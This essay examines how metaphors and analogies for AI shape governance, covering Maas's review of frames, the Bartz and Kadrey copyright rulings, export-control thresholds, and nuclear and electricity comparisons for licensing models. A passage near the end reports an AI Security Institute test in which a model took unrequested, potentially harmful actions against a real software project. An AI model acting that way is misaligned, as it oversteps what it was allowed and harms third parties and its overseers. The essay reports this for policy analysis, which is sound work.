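# Choosing metaphors and analogies for AI in governance writing

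## What Maas's 2023 review says about comparisons and AI policy

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) policy often compare AI to something their readers already know, and the choice of comparison can affect which rules seem to apply. Suppose a chatbot produces a false and damaging statement about a real person. If a US court treats the chatbot as a kind of search engine, the company behind it may be able to rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. If the court treats the same chatbot as a creator of new content, the company loses that protection and can be held liable for the statement.

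The Institute for Law & AI published *AI is Like…*, a literature review by its senior research fellow Matthijs Maas, in autumn 2023. The review collects comparisons that experts, policymakers and the public have made for AI, and examines how each might affect policy. People in these debates tend to make a comparison quickly or attack someone else's. Maas wanted them to notice when they do this, know the alternatives, and have some way to judge whether a comparison suits its purpose.

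Maas defines a metaphor or analogy as a way of framing an AI issue that someone communicates by referring to a different phenomenon, technology or historical event. The speaker assumes that the two are alike in some respect, such as a technical, architectural, political or moral one, and that respect matters for how one evaluates the issue or responds to it. Strictly, an analogy differs from a metaphor in that people use it to explain or predict something, but Maas uses the two words almost interchangeably because people seem to process both in similar ways. "Comparison" can stand for either. A comparison's source is the familiar thing it refers to, such as a search engine or a nuclear weapon. "Frame" is a broader term for any way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some features and leaves out others.

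### Five stages, from invention to the courts

Maas finds that comparisons influence technologies at every stage from the laboratory to the courtroom, beginning with innovation. A label can help an idea survive when investors and engineers decide which ideas to back. When General Motors abruptly cancelled its EV1 electric car, the industry went into a downturn. On one account that Maas cites, describing an electric vehicle as a "computer on wheels" did much to keep engineers and money in the field through the early 2000s.

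A comparison also affects which disciplines study what a technology does to society, and what tools they bring. Once people likened software code to legal text, legal scholars could ask what code means and does in society, and not only how programmers write it.

Legislatures never consider most possible harms, so it also matters what puts an issue on the regulatory agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines emphasized the injuries those weapons cause, which helped their push for bans. The same approach was less helpful to the campaign against "killer robots".

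When officials make policy, the frame they use influences which problems they see and which legal tools they choose. If they call an AI system a product, they can readily apply product safety law. But that law does little about risks that arise during development, and it is poorly suited to damage to fundamental rights that is hard to classify as consumer harm. Officials can also use several frames at once. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, found three in the European Union's AI Act: AI as a product that needs a conformity assessment, as infrastructure with obligations that vary by area of use, and as an intermediary with duties to disclose information. They call this habit of borrowing categories an "analogy trap" and propose treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, states and enterprises. That proposal is also hard to state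 without a comparison, as their title suggests.

The last stage is legislation and the courts. Judges routinely reason by analogy, and stretching an old law is often easier than passing a new one. In class actions against the makers of AI image generators, the plaintiffs described the programs as collage tools that store compressed copies of the pictures in their training data. Some critics replied that the models store no such copies, and preferred to compare a model to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. Under that comparison, training would either fall outside copyright law or count as fair use.

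### Cyberspace, data and autonomous weapons

For more than a decade, the US military described the internet and related systems as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and outer space. A domain of conflict suggests armed forces to operate in it, and Maas credits the term with expanding the military's role in cybersecurity and supporting the creation of US Cyber Command. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Maas quotes, points out that another label, "Information Superhighway", suggests a road network that the federal government funds and regulates.

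Lawyers had disagreed widely about whether any law applied to cyber operations. Analogies to physical space helped bring them towards agreement that international law governs what states do in cyberspace, as Crootof recounts in Just Security's *Weapon, Combatant, Child, Animal*. Maas calls this kind of comparison a "foundational metaphor", one so embedded in policy that people may no longer notice it is a comparison.

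People still use several competing comparisons for data. Those who call it the new oil treat it as a commodity that belongs to whoever extracts it and that states compete over. They tend to skip where the data came from and whether anyone took it unfairly. Those who compare it to sunlight see a resource that is everywhere and that society should pool and share, which gives less weight to individual privacy claims. If data is a public utility, it needs public investment and new institutions, such as trusts that manage access to it. Treating it as labour gives the people who generate it ownership rights against the companies that profit from it.

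The Economist's *Are data more like oil or sunlight?* (2020) gives an economic reason why more than one of these can fit. Many people can use the same data without using it up, as with sunlight, but encryption can keep others out, as with oil in a private well. Both comparisons are also imperfect. Unlike barrels of oil, data sets differ so much in origin, purpose and reliability that buyers and sellers struggle to agree on a price. Unlike sunlight, good data is expensive to generate and can reveal a great deal about a firm or a person. The article associates the oil comparison with the United States, the idea of data as a public good under ultimate government control with China, and the infrastructure comparison with many European regulators.

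Comparisons have the sharpest legal consequences for autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets on their own. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (Crootof, 2018) compares them to weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals. Under the law of armed conflict, a weapon's design and capabilities determine whether it is lawful, while the rules for combatants work through training and accountability because combatants can obey or break the law.

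Parties to a conflict must distinguish lawful targets from civilians. Deploying an autonomous system is lawful under this requirement if the system is judged as a weapon, because a commander can use it in ways that respect the distinction. It is unlawful if the system is judged as a combatant, because no system at the time Crootof wrote could reliably draw the distinction for itself.

Child soldiers and animals seem closer matches because both act independently and sometimes unpredictably, and international criminal law holds neither liable for war crimes. But these comparisons offer little legal guidance. The ban on child soldiers exists to protect children, and machines don't need that protection. There is almost no relevant law on animals, even though armies have used them; in the Second World War, trained dogs carried explosives under enemy tanks. Crootof concluded that all four comparisons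 misdescribe the technology and that states need new law, though she allowed that a comparison can work for a single issue. A self-driving truck may count as a vehicle for speed limits, and as a driver or an employee for liability after a crash.

### The list of 55 frames

The longest part of the review is a table of frames for AI, which Maas calls an atlas, with notes on what each frame emphasises to policymakers. Maas counts 55 frames, though the table has 56 rows, and many rows hold several comparisons (electricity, fire and the internal combustion engine share one). Maas sorts the frames under five themes.

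| Theme | Example frame | What it brings forward for policymakers |
|---|---|---|
| Essence: what AI is | Black box | Opacity, loss of human understanding and control, weak accountability |
| | Field of science | Sound research methods, data sharing, scientific freedom and openness |
| Operation: how AI works | Technology base ("foundation model") | Reuse for unplanned purposes, errors that carry over into later models, developer liability |
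| | Pattern-matcher ("stochastic parrot") | Bias, mimicry of intelligence, fundamental limits |
| Relation: how people relate to AI | Tool | Reliability and engineering; no special relation to AI as a subject |
| | Legal entity | Partial legal personhood for practical reasons such as liability |
| Function: how people use AI | Judge | Due process, the rule of law, bias |
| | Labour substitute | Retraining, compensation, economic disruption |
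| Impact: unintended risks and benefits | Societal pollutant | Damage to the quality and reliability of online information |
| | Driver of catastrophic or existential risk | Alignment with human values; whether to pause or halt progress |

The notes in the table are short, and for some frames they suggest conflicting effects. Maas warns, for instance, that "black box" can draw attention away from the human decisions behind a system and make the technology look impossible to change, although people usually use the phrase to complain about a lack of accountability. Some rows also fit Maas's starting definition only loosely. "Labour substitute" and "generator of legal uncertainty" describe effects of AI without comparing it to anything else.

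Maas writes that a metaphor "cannot be 'wrong,' only more tenuous", and that different metaphors may suit different purposes and regulators, so the table is not a ranking. It is also not a case against comparisons in general, since Maas doesn't think people could avoid them if they tried. The review does warn about careless use, and it ends with five questions for examining a comparison and a discussion of "governance misspecification", Maas's term for when the wording of a rule diverges from its goal.

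Maas's table has no row for "new species", a popular description of AI. The nearest rows are organism, alien, animal, and next evolutionary stage or successor. The organism frame is about how AI's behaviour develops and what causes it, the alien frame about inhumanity, incomprehensibility and deception, the animal frame about protection from abuse and the owner's liability, and the successor frame about the long-run future of humanity. A writer who says "new species" could mean any of these, and Maas's notes on one row do not carry over to the others.

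### The review as evidence

This evidence for the power of comparisons is stronger in some cases than in others. For autonomous weapons, the link between the comparison and the result is a matter of legal logic, which anyone can check by reading the rules for weapons beside the rules for combatants. It is less clear why a lawyer picks one comparison over the other, and Crootof notes that both sides of the debate over a ban switch between them. Supporters treat the systems as combatants when they argue that killer robots will break the law of targeting, and as weapons when they argue that a ban is feasible because states have banned weapons before. Opponents treat them as weapons when they point out that soldiers can use them lawfully, and as combatants when they add that a robot, unlike a human soldier, never gets tired or vengeful. In Just Security, Crootof blamed the poor fit of both comparisons,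 not bad faith, and admitted to having made the same switch. Still, if people change comparisons to suit the point they are making, the comparisons may influence their conclusions less than they appear to.

This problem is worse in the political cases. Some groups within the US Department of Defense used the language of a cyber domain to argue for Cyber Command. They had reasons to want it whatever the internet was called, and nobody can tell from the history alone whether they would have failed with a different word. Similarly, The Economist noted that Microsoft, a keen advocate of open data, makes little money directly from data but a good deal from tools for handling it.

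Maas's account of Soviet computing is another example. In the early 1950s, anti-American campaigns attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience", and Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the analogy between man and machine. Soviet scientists came to see computers as "tools to think with", not as thinking machines, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. Rejecting the analogy may well have helped hold the field back, but the ideological campaign that accompanied it could have done so by itself.

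To separate a comparison's effect on policy from that of the interests behind it, a researcher would have to change the comparison and keep everything else fixed. An experiment that Maas cites did this by describing crime as either a beast or a virus. Without such an experiment, it would help to count the comparisons that caught on but had no effect on policy. Maas mostly chose cases in which a comparison and a policy went together, which is reasonable for illustration but may make comparisons seem to influence policy more regularly than they do.

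Maas describes the list of frames as non-exhaustive and does not record how often people use each frame, so common and rare comparisons each get one row. The sorting also rests on one person's judgment. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, argues that research on political metaphor generally has this problem, because scholars define "frame" inconsistently and often invent new categories for each study, which makes their results hard to compare. Stone does not discuss Maas, but the criticism applies. It also partly applies to Stone's own remedy, a scheme of 49 frames drawn from a database of 685 metaphors and checked against 82 earlier studies. For example, a metaphor that describes a nation's future as the path of a boat could go under "journey" or "machine", and Stone had to pick one. Stone leaves it to future research to test whether a second person would sort the metaphors in the same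 way.

Later writers have mostly used the review as a catalogue. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites it for the range of comparisons in use, then examines one of them much more systematically, searching academic databases with stated criteria and finding 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* presents it to legal readers as advice to choose figures of speech with care, and adds that some frames contradict each other, since calling AI a black box implies that nobody can understand it, while calling it an organism implies that scientists can study and explain it. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research, includes the review's five themes as one of several general taxonomies. Another taxonomy in the survey orders comparisons by how much agency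 they attribute to AI, from machine to deity.

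## How to check a comparison before using it

Maas ends the review with five broad questions to ask about any metaphor for AI, and adds that the method still needs a good deal of work. For someone with a draft in front of them, the questions turn into five steps:

1. Find the comparison in the draft, and the feature of AI it is meant to explain.
2. List other comparisons that could explain the same feature.
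3. Write down what each one brings forward, and whether it gets that right.
4. Write down what each one hides, and what follows from hiding it.
5. Trace the rules, coalitions and institutions that each one favours.

In the fourth step, Maas asks which features a metaphor leaves out and what the consequences are. A writer can make this step stricter by also looking for the breaking point, a difference between AI and the source of the comparison that undoes the policy conclusion. That wording is not Maas's, but it helps a writer decide when to drop a comparison. A list of missing features isn't enough for that, because every comparison leaves something out.

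### Schoolchildren and language models

In June 2025, two judges of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed about a comparison, which makes it a good test of the steps. Authors had sued two AI companies for training large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on their books without permission. Both companies relied on fair use, a defence in US copyright law. Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original work.

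In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the authors argued that trained models would lead to a mass of works competing with theirs. Judge William Alsup assumed they were right, but wrote that their complaint was no different from a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works", and that copyright law does not protect authors against such competition. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy". He wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time.

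Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether a rush of new books can count as harm to the market for older books when the new ones don't copy the old. Alsup said no. Chhabria called this harm market dilution and expected it to win many future cases for authors. Both companies still won on fair use for training, though Anthropic lost on a separate point, the pirated books it had kept in a permanent library. Meta won because the thirteen authors suing it had barely raised dilution and offered no meaningful evidence of it. Chhabria's rejection of the comparison therefore didn't change who won, but it pointed later plaintiffs to the argument they would need to prove.

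Alsup's order uses a version of the schoolchildren comparison earlier, in its passage on the purpose of the copying. The authors had argued that training a model was like training a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid it. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion, because nobody can charge readers each time they remember a book or draw on it in their own writing. The comparison there is about how a model learns, while in the later passage on market harm it is about how much a model can produce. A writer who notes the comparison but not the feature being compared would miss this change.

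Other comparisons are harder to spot. The word "training" suggests a pupil, and Chhabria put "trained" in quotation marks the first time he used it. He also used metaphors when he wrote of AI "flooding" and "diluting" the market.

The alternatives in the second step have to explain the same feature. Maas reports that in the earlier lawsuits over image generators, people argued over whether a model is a collage tool or an art inspector. Both comparisons are mainly about what a model keeps from its training data, so they are little help with market harm. Alsup's order shows how separate the two issues are. He assumed that the models had stored compressed copies of the books, much as the "collage tool" plaintiffs claimed, and still found the training to be fair use. The authors who sued had not alleged that any infringing text reached users.

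For market harm, a better alternative would be something that produces many books. Neither judge proposed one, but an example would be a ghostwriting firm that studies successful novels and then sells new ones in the same genres at very low prices.

Comparing a model to schoolchildren emphasizes learning, which most people want to encourage, and the way pupils pick up style and technique without reproducing what they read. This fits what users saw on the facts in Bartz. Comparing a model to a ghostwriting firm emphasizes volume, price and the profit motive. That comparison fits when someone uses a model to fill an online bookshop, but not when someone uses the same model to write computer code.

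The comparison with schoolchildren leaves out speed and scale. Few pupils become novelists, and those who do take years. Chhabria made this objection, but the comparison with a ghostwriting firm suggests that it is incomplete. A firm of human writers could outsell every author it had studied and owe them nothing, provided it obtained the books lawfully and didn't copy their text, because large-scale competition is not unlawful in itself. The AI company differs from both the firm and the schoolchildren because it copies the books to train its model. That copying is why it needs a fair use defence and why a court considers market harm. The copying and the scale are both needed to defeat Alsup's conclusion.

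Even then a writer needs evidence. Chhabria said the authors had not shown that Meta's model could write such books, that those books would compete with theirs, how many sales they would lose, or how much of the threat came from training on copyrighted books. The answers would vary with the book. Someone who wants Sarah Silverman's memoir may not accept a machine-written substitute, while a reader of romance novels might. Meta's expert had found no visible effect on the authors' sales shortly after Meta released Llama 3, one version of its model.

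In the fifth step, comparing models to schoolchildren supports a rule that companies must obtain their books lawfully but owe nothing more for training models on them. If models are instead treated as a source of mass competition, companies will often need licences, and Chhabria expected publishers to start negotiating licences that cover many books at once.

The coalitions aren't simply authors on one side and technology companies on the other. The Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, called the schoolchildren comparison "absurd" in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*. But Authors Alliance, an authors' group, was sceptical of Chhabria's reasoning. Its *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) argues that AI has so far tended to enhance human research and creative work more than replace it.

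Both judges' approaches leave the matter with the courts, whereas "labour substitute", a frame on Maas's list, would point towards retraining and compensation, which are more naturally work for a legislature. The same source can also favour opposite rules depending on whether the writer offers it as a model or as a warning, a distinction Hatz draws for nuclear weapons.

### Lists of differences and lists of frames

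Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard, describe two tools in *Thinking in Time* (1986) that can help with parts of this. They advise listing the similarities and differences between then and now before drawing a lesson from a historical parallel. They also recommend sorting the facts of the present case into what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed. In the copyright example, it is known that models write quickly, and presumed that readers will buy the results instead of the plaintiffs' books.

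Listing likenesses and differences separately makes a writer consider the differences before reaching a conclusion, but the writer still has to work out which differences would change the policy. *Analysis of key AI analogies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes these lists for AI and the brain. It notes that the brain does not learn by backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, and that neurons usually fire at most about 250 times per second, while computer chips run through billions of steps in that time. Speed may be important to a question about market harm, where the learning algorithm is irrelevant, but the algorithm might matter more than speed to a question about whether AI has experiences.

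The other tool, Stone's list of 49 narrative frames, helps writers find comparisons. The frames are the stories that political metaphors draw on, such as war, a journey, a machine or a disease. To build the list, Stone split each metaphor in the database, such as "argument is war", at the word "is" or "are", grouped the familiar halves (here, "war") by theme, and adjusted the groups using the earlier studies. The list has 22 main frames and 27 narrower ones. For example, "race" and "quest" both come under "journey".

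A draft that contains "front lines", "battleground" and "minefield" uses a war frame even if it never compares AI policy to a war. The writer can then ask who the enemy is supposed to be. Frames can also combine, as war and race do in "arms race".

The list has gaps and can give false alarms. Stone counts "deploying AI safety" as war language, but "deploy" is also ordinary software vocabulary, so a match is only a reason to look again. The paper covers only two of the main frames in detail, war and journey, and the studies behind the list are all in English. The list also has no frame for school or learning, so someone checking Alsup's order against it could easily miss the comparison to schoolchildren, though Chhabria's "flood" and "dilution" would probably fit under weather and substance.

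### Would plain description be safer?

Because comparisons need this much checking, it may be better to simply describe what AI systems do. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues for doing this instead of using anthropomorphic language, which gives AI systems human capacities or traits. When a policy refers to AI making a decision, readers can more easily overlook the people who chose the data, the objective and the threshold. Brookings recommends that statutes use verbs such as "detect", "classify", "score" and "rank", and keep "decide" for people and institutions. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a rule would name the contractor that runs a face-matching algorithm, the developer, the training data and the thresholds.

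A purchase contract for software that can "see an apple" is harder to test against than one that defines the image conditions and the tolerable error. According to *AI metaphor studies* (2025), Inie, Zukerman and Bender (2026) describe eight categories of anthropomorphic wording and give advice on avoiding them.

This is good advice for statutes and contracts, and a writer who follows it there can still use comparisons to explain the subject elsewhere. But plain wording also frames AI. Brookings calls AI systems "engineered products", and Maas faults the product frame for missing risks that arise during development. Brookings also recommends the verb "optimize", and Maas's list of frames includes "optimization process".

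Plain wording can also leave out the reasoning. The U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, states Alsup's holding without the comparison to schoolchildren. It says the court declined to recognise market harm from competing works that language models make possible. This is clear and accurate, but it doesn't explain why the court took that view. The comparison did explain it, which gave Chhabria a specific argument to dispute.

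Maas replies to the objection by arguing that definitions frame an issue too, even those that try to stick to technical features. As evidence, Maas cites *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019), which sorts definitions of AI into two broad types. The first compares AI with human thought or behaviour, and the second refers to an ideal, such as correct reasoning or success at a specified task. Of 18 AI researchers who wrote their own definition, 72% used the second type, and in a separate survey of 86 researchers, 65% preferred examples of it. In 40 policy documents from 2017 to 2019, 57% of the definitions were of the first type, and 15 of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

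Krafft and colleagues worried that defining AI by its likeness to humans would draw regulators towards hypothetical machines and away from systems already in use, such as automated licence plate readers. In the survey, 80% of researchers agreed that these readers are AI, but government employees in an earlier study of city technology policy had not classed them as AI. Officials might not apply a rule on "AI" to plate readers if they didn't think it covered them.

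This supports Maas's claim that definitions differ in what they emphasise. It is weaker evidence that they influence policy, because the samples are small and the study did not measure what regulators later did. Some of the documents also came from companies and non-governmental organisations rather than governments. The worry about hypothetical machines applies less than it did in 2019. Alsup's order describes Anthropic's chatbot Claude as "mimicking human reading and writing", so a definition based on human-like behaviour now covers products that people use every day.

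### When the wording becomes law

Maas warns that choosing one metaphor can hide the fact that others are always available. Alsup's order arguably did this when it took a comparison that suited the question of learning and applied it to market harm. A comparison can also leave out a trait of the technology or imply one it doesn't have. Some people debating whether to publish AI models that could be misused compare AI research to cybersecurity, where disclosing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders patch it. Maas points out that AI may exploit weaknesses in society, which can be much harder to patch, if they can be patched at all.

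This kind of mistake is harder to correct once it is in legislation. Laws often regulate a particular object or practice as a stand-in for a broader goal. If lawmakers misunderstood the technology, or the technology changes, people can comply with the law without achieving its goal. Maas calls this governance misspecification. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, did not account for a later Soviet system that could position nuclear weapons in space without technically putting them "in orbit".

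Maas also cites the US export controls on high-performance computers in the 1990s. To keep computing power with military uses from countries such as China and Russia, the rules required a licence for any computer above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996, exporters could sell civilian buyers in those countries a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. The government kept raising the limit as ordinary computers improved, to 28,000 in August 2000, for example. The limit reached 190,000 in January 2002, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office).

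Raising the limit dealt with faster machines but couldn't solve the problem of clustering. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains that the rules applied to individual computers, but buyers could link many slower, uncontrolled ones into a cluster. Clusters built from readily available parts had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. GAO judged the system ineffective. A Commerce Department advisory committee had examined three other measures, none of which would have solved the clustering problem.

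The gap was probably smaller in practice than these figures suggest, since officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. MTOPS also measured only raw speed, and GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) had already noted that it did not show how well a given machine would perform a given task. By 2006 the government had replaced MTOPS with another measure, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

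MTOPS is about as plain and operational as a legal term can be, so avoiding metaphor would not have prevented any of this. A writer who proposes a technical threshold can at least state its goal next to it, so later readers can tell when the threshold no longer serves that goal.

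## One policy question seen through nuclear weapons, electricity and a new species

Should a developer need a government licence before it releases its most capable AI models? Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious proposals in the US Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The one they call a full licensing regime, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a company to wait for approval before release. That is stricter than a power to block, which lets a company release a model if the regulator does nothing. An executive order of June 2026 had already set up a framework for companies to share models with federal evaluators, but the Hoover Institution (2026) describes the framework as voluntary.

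People answer the licence question differently depending on whether they think of AI as a nuclear technology, as electricity or as a new species. The nuclear comparison alone can produce several answers.

### Bombs, treaties and power plants

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons has won out over all the others. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended that the US race to advanced AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have pointed instead to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites.

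These people have different parts of nuclear history in mind, and most of those parts have little to do with licences. If AI is like the bomb, a licence is far too weak, because no government lets a private company keep a nuclear weapon, whatever tests it passes. The purpose of a Manhattan Project is to build the technology before rivals do, so a licence would look like an obstacle. Non-proliferation works by limiting who can have a technology and guarding the materials it needs, which for AI suggests controls on advanced chips rather than a check on each release. An agency like the IAEA wouldn't issue the licence either, since the IAEA checks whether states keep their commitments and leaves reactor licensing to national regulators.

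Nuclear power fits the question best. A company must satisfy a regulator that it can run a reactor safely before it is allowed to do so. In *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Chen (2026) reports that OpenAI's former safety lead wants releases to involve "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". The focus on national regulation also matches the view in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) that governing AI at home is more urgent than aiming for international frameworks.

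Writers can also draw on nuclear power without proposing that AI be licensed. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would sort AI models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear hazards. It would also place federal examiners inside the leading companies to check safeguards while models are being built. For commercial models, it relies on these examiners rather than proposing a licence.

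One of the four groups of research in Hatz's review covers domestic safety rules, and Hatz finds this group quite optimistic. Some of these works propose "affirmative safety", a principle from nuclear regulation that requires developers to show that certain risks stay below a preset threshold. Others borrow from nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for an accident, caps what it has to pay and requires insurance or a government guarantee.

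In both nuclear power and AI, a private company runs something that could hurt people far away who cannot judge the danger for themselves. But the comparison hides how much harder a model is to examine than a reactor. A reactor has one main purpose and stays where it was built, but people use a released model for tasks its developer never considered, and anyone can copy it if the developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work.

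A licence works only if examiners can recognise a dangerous model before release. If they can't, it delays every model without stopping the dangerous ones. Their ability to do this probably depends on the kind of danger. They can test directly whether a model can break into a computer network, but they can't test for a misuse that nobody has thought of.

### What the critics of the nuclear comparison reject

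In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Horowitz and Kahn give three reasons why the comparison breaks down:

- AI has uses across the whole economy, while the use of nuclear technology that matters most in world politics is a weapon.
- AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce enough for governments to control. Advanced chips come closest, but there are reports of large-scale smuggling of them to China.
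- A country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and even an old one changes its standing. The value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

The second and third reasons count against treating AI like nuclear weapons or their materials. They have little bearing on the comparison with nuclear power licensing, which doesn't depend on the scarcity of uranium or the strategic value of a weapon. Only the first reason also applies to licensing, because general uses are hard to foresee.

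Horowitz and Kahn prefer models such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. But the FDA has to approve a new drug before a company can sell it, so someone could accept everything they write about nuclear weapons and still want AI to be licensed.

Hatz's review lists further differences that researchers have raised. AI is software, so it is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and it develops faster. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. There is also less agreement about AI's risks than there was about nuclear risks after the bombing of Hiroshima.

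Even researchers who want to control chips the way governments control uranium admit the idea has limits. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. And once someone releases a model's weights, others can use the model without repeating the training, which could undermine controls on the hardware. Nuclear technology has no direct parallel to this. The proposal Hatz discusses most closely here, by Sastry and colleagues, therefore borrows the general logic of controlling an input without copying the uranium rules.

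Hatz replies to the critics that researchers use the nuclear comparison in ways that don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. It can supply concepts, such as "mutual assured AI malfunction", which adapts nuclear deterrence to a world in which rivals hold back because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. It can also supply warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that locks in one country's lead may fail for the same reason. Finally, the comparison can make bolder options easier to discuss, since governments in the 1940s seriously considered handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body.

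This is a good defence of the research, but it is less helpful to arguments for licensing. Someone who says that AI models need a licence because reactors need one is transferring a policy directly, and Hatz accepts that direct transfer requires close similarity. The last of Hatz's uses also needs some care, because a historical precedent can make a drastic proposal seem respectable whether or not it is a good idea.

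Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but she finds one helpful. A US president can order a nuclear launch alone, and members of Congress have proposed limits on that power for first strikes. The head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons considers the comparison useful to the extent that it shows the danger of leaving so much to one person. That is a reasonable argument for requiring a licence, which would add a second decision-maker, but it provides no criteria for granting one.

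The similarity ends once the decision is made, because a warhead kills directly, while a released model does harm when other people misuse it. Gibbons quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to publicly releasing a capability that anyone can use and improve.

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. A licence for new, highly capable models would not affect open models already in circulation. It might reduce resold access if the regulator made companies check who their customers are. The centre also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks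 it had seen, and that remedy is closer to the policy people draw from the electricity analogy.

### Electricity as a reason for lighter rules, or heavier ones

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-developed case of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, meaning that it may transform society, but over decades, and that people can stay in control of it. Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came only after owners redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

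Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences for building or distributing powerful AI. Whether an output is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They think email filters, browser protections and staff training are better defences. They add that malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule, and that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. Licensing would also leave the market to fewer companies, so a single flaw could affect everything built on their models, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

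They also argue that a state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they consider the belief that AI will be catastrophically hard to control one of these. They would instead build resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Their measures include early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI themselves.

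They don't reject every nuclear comparison. For accidents caused by ordinary AI applications, they think the right comparison is nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. The comparison is partly a warning, because people near the plants bore the risks and the resulting backlash is widely thought to have held the industry back.

Comparing AI to electricity correctly suggests that AI has many different uses. A hospital and a bank need different rules, and each already has a regulator. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. She objects that this is the wrong question, and that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

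That objection is about how large the change will be, but how quickly harm can happen matters more for a licence. The history of factories is a poor guide to that speed. Owners took decades to profit from electricity because they had to reorganise their businesses, whereas an attacker doesn't have to reorganise anything to break into a company's network.

The comparison also hides that some AI systems act on their own. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), an October report by the UK AI Security Institute, describes a test in which a model took potentially harmful actions, which nobody had asked for, against a real software project. The institute says no harm resulted. The model's cyber safeguards were off, so the test is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

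Narayanan and Kapoor do consider systems that act against their developers' intentions. They regard a resulting catastrophe as speculative, and expect such systems to fail in low-stakes settings before anyone trusts them in higher-stakes ones. The incident partly supports them, since a test did expose the behaviour. But the test also reached someone outside it, which is a difficulty for an argument that relies on early trials to catch problems safely.

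Regulating only uses fails here. Rules for users may be enough if users choose everything a system does, but when a model does something no user chose, somebody needs to have examined the model itself. That is a reason to test models before release, although a law could require the tests without requiring a licence.

Electricity can also suggest heavier regulation, because in many places it is a public utility. Altman has said he sees a future in which "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". In *AI as a Public Utility*, Sitaraman (2026) explains that utilities tend to be services that many other activities depend on, in markets where competition works badly. For example, one or two companies may serve everyone most efficiently, or customers may find it too costly to switch. Utility law aims for fair prices, reliable service, equal treatment of similar customers and wide access.

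A utility regulator might well limit who can offer AI, since Sitaraman lists preventing destructive competition among the goals of this kind of law. But the regulator would be worrying about market power. A company could charge fair prices, treat every customer alike and still release a dangerous model. A writer who compares AI to electricity therefore has to say whether they mean a technology that spreads slowly or a service that everyone depends on.

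### A species that companies own

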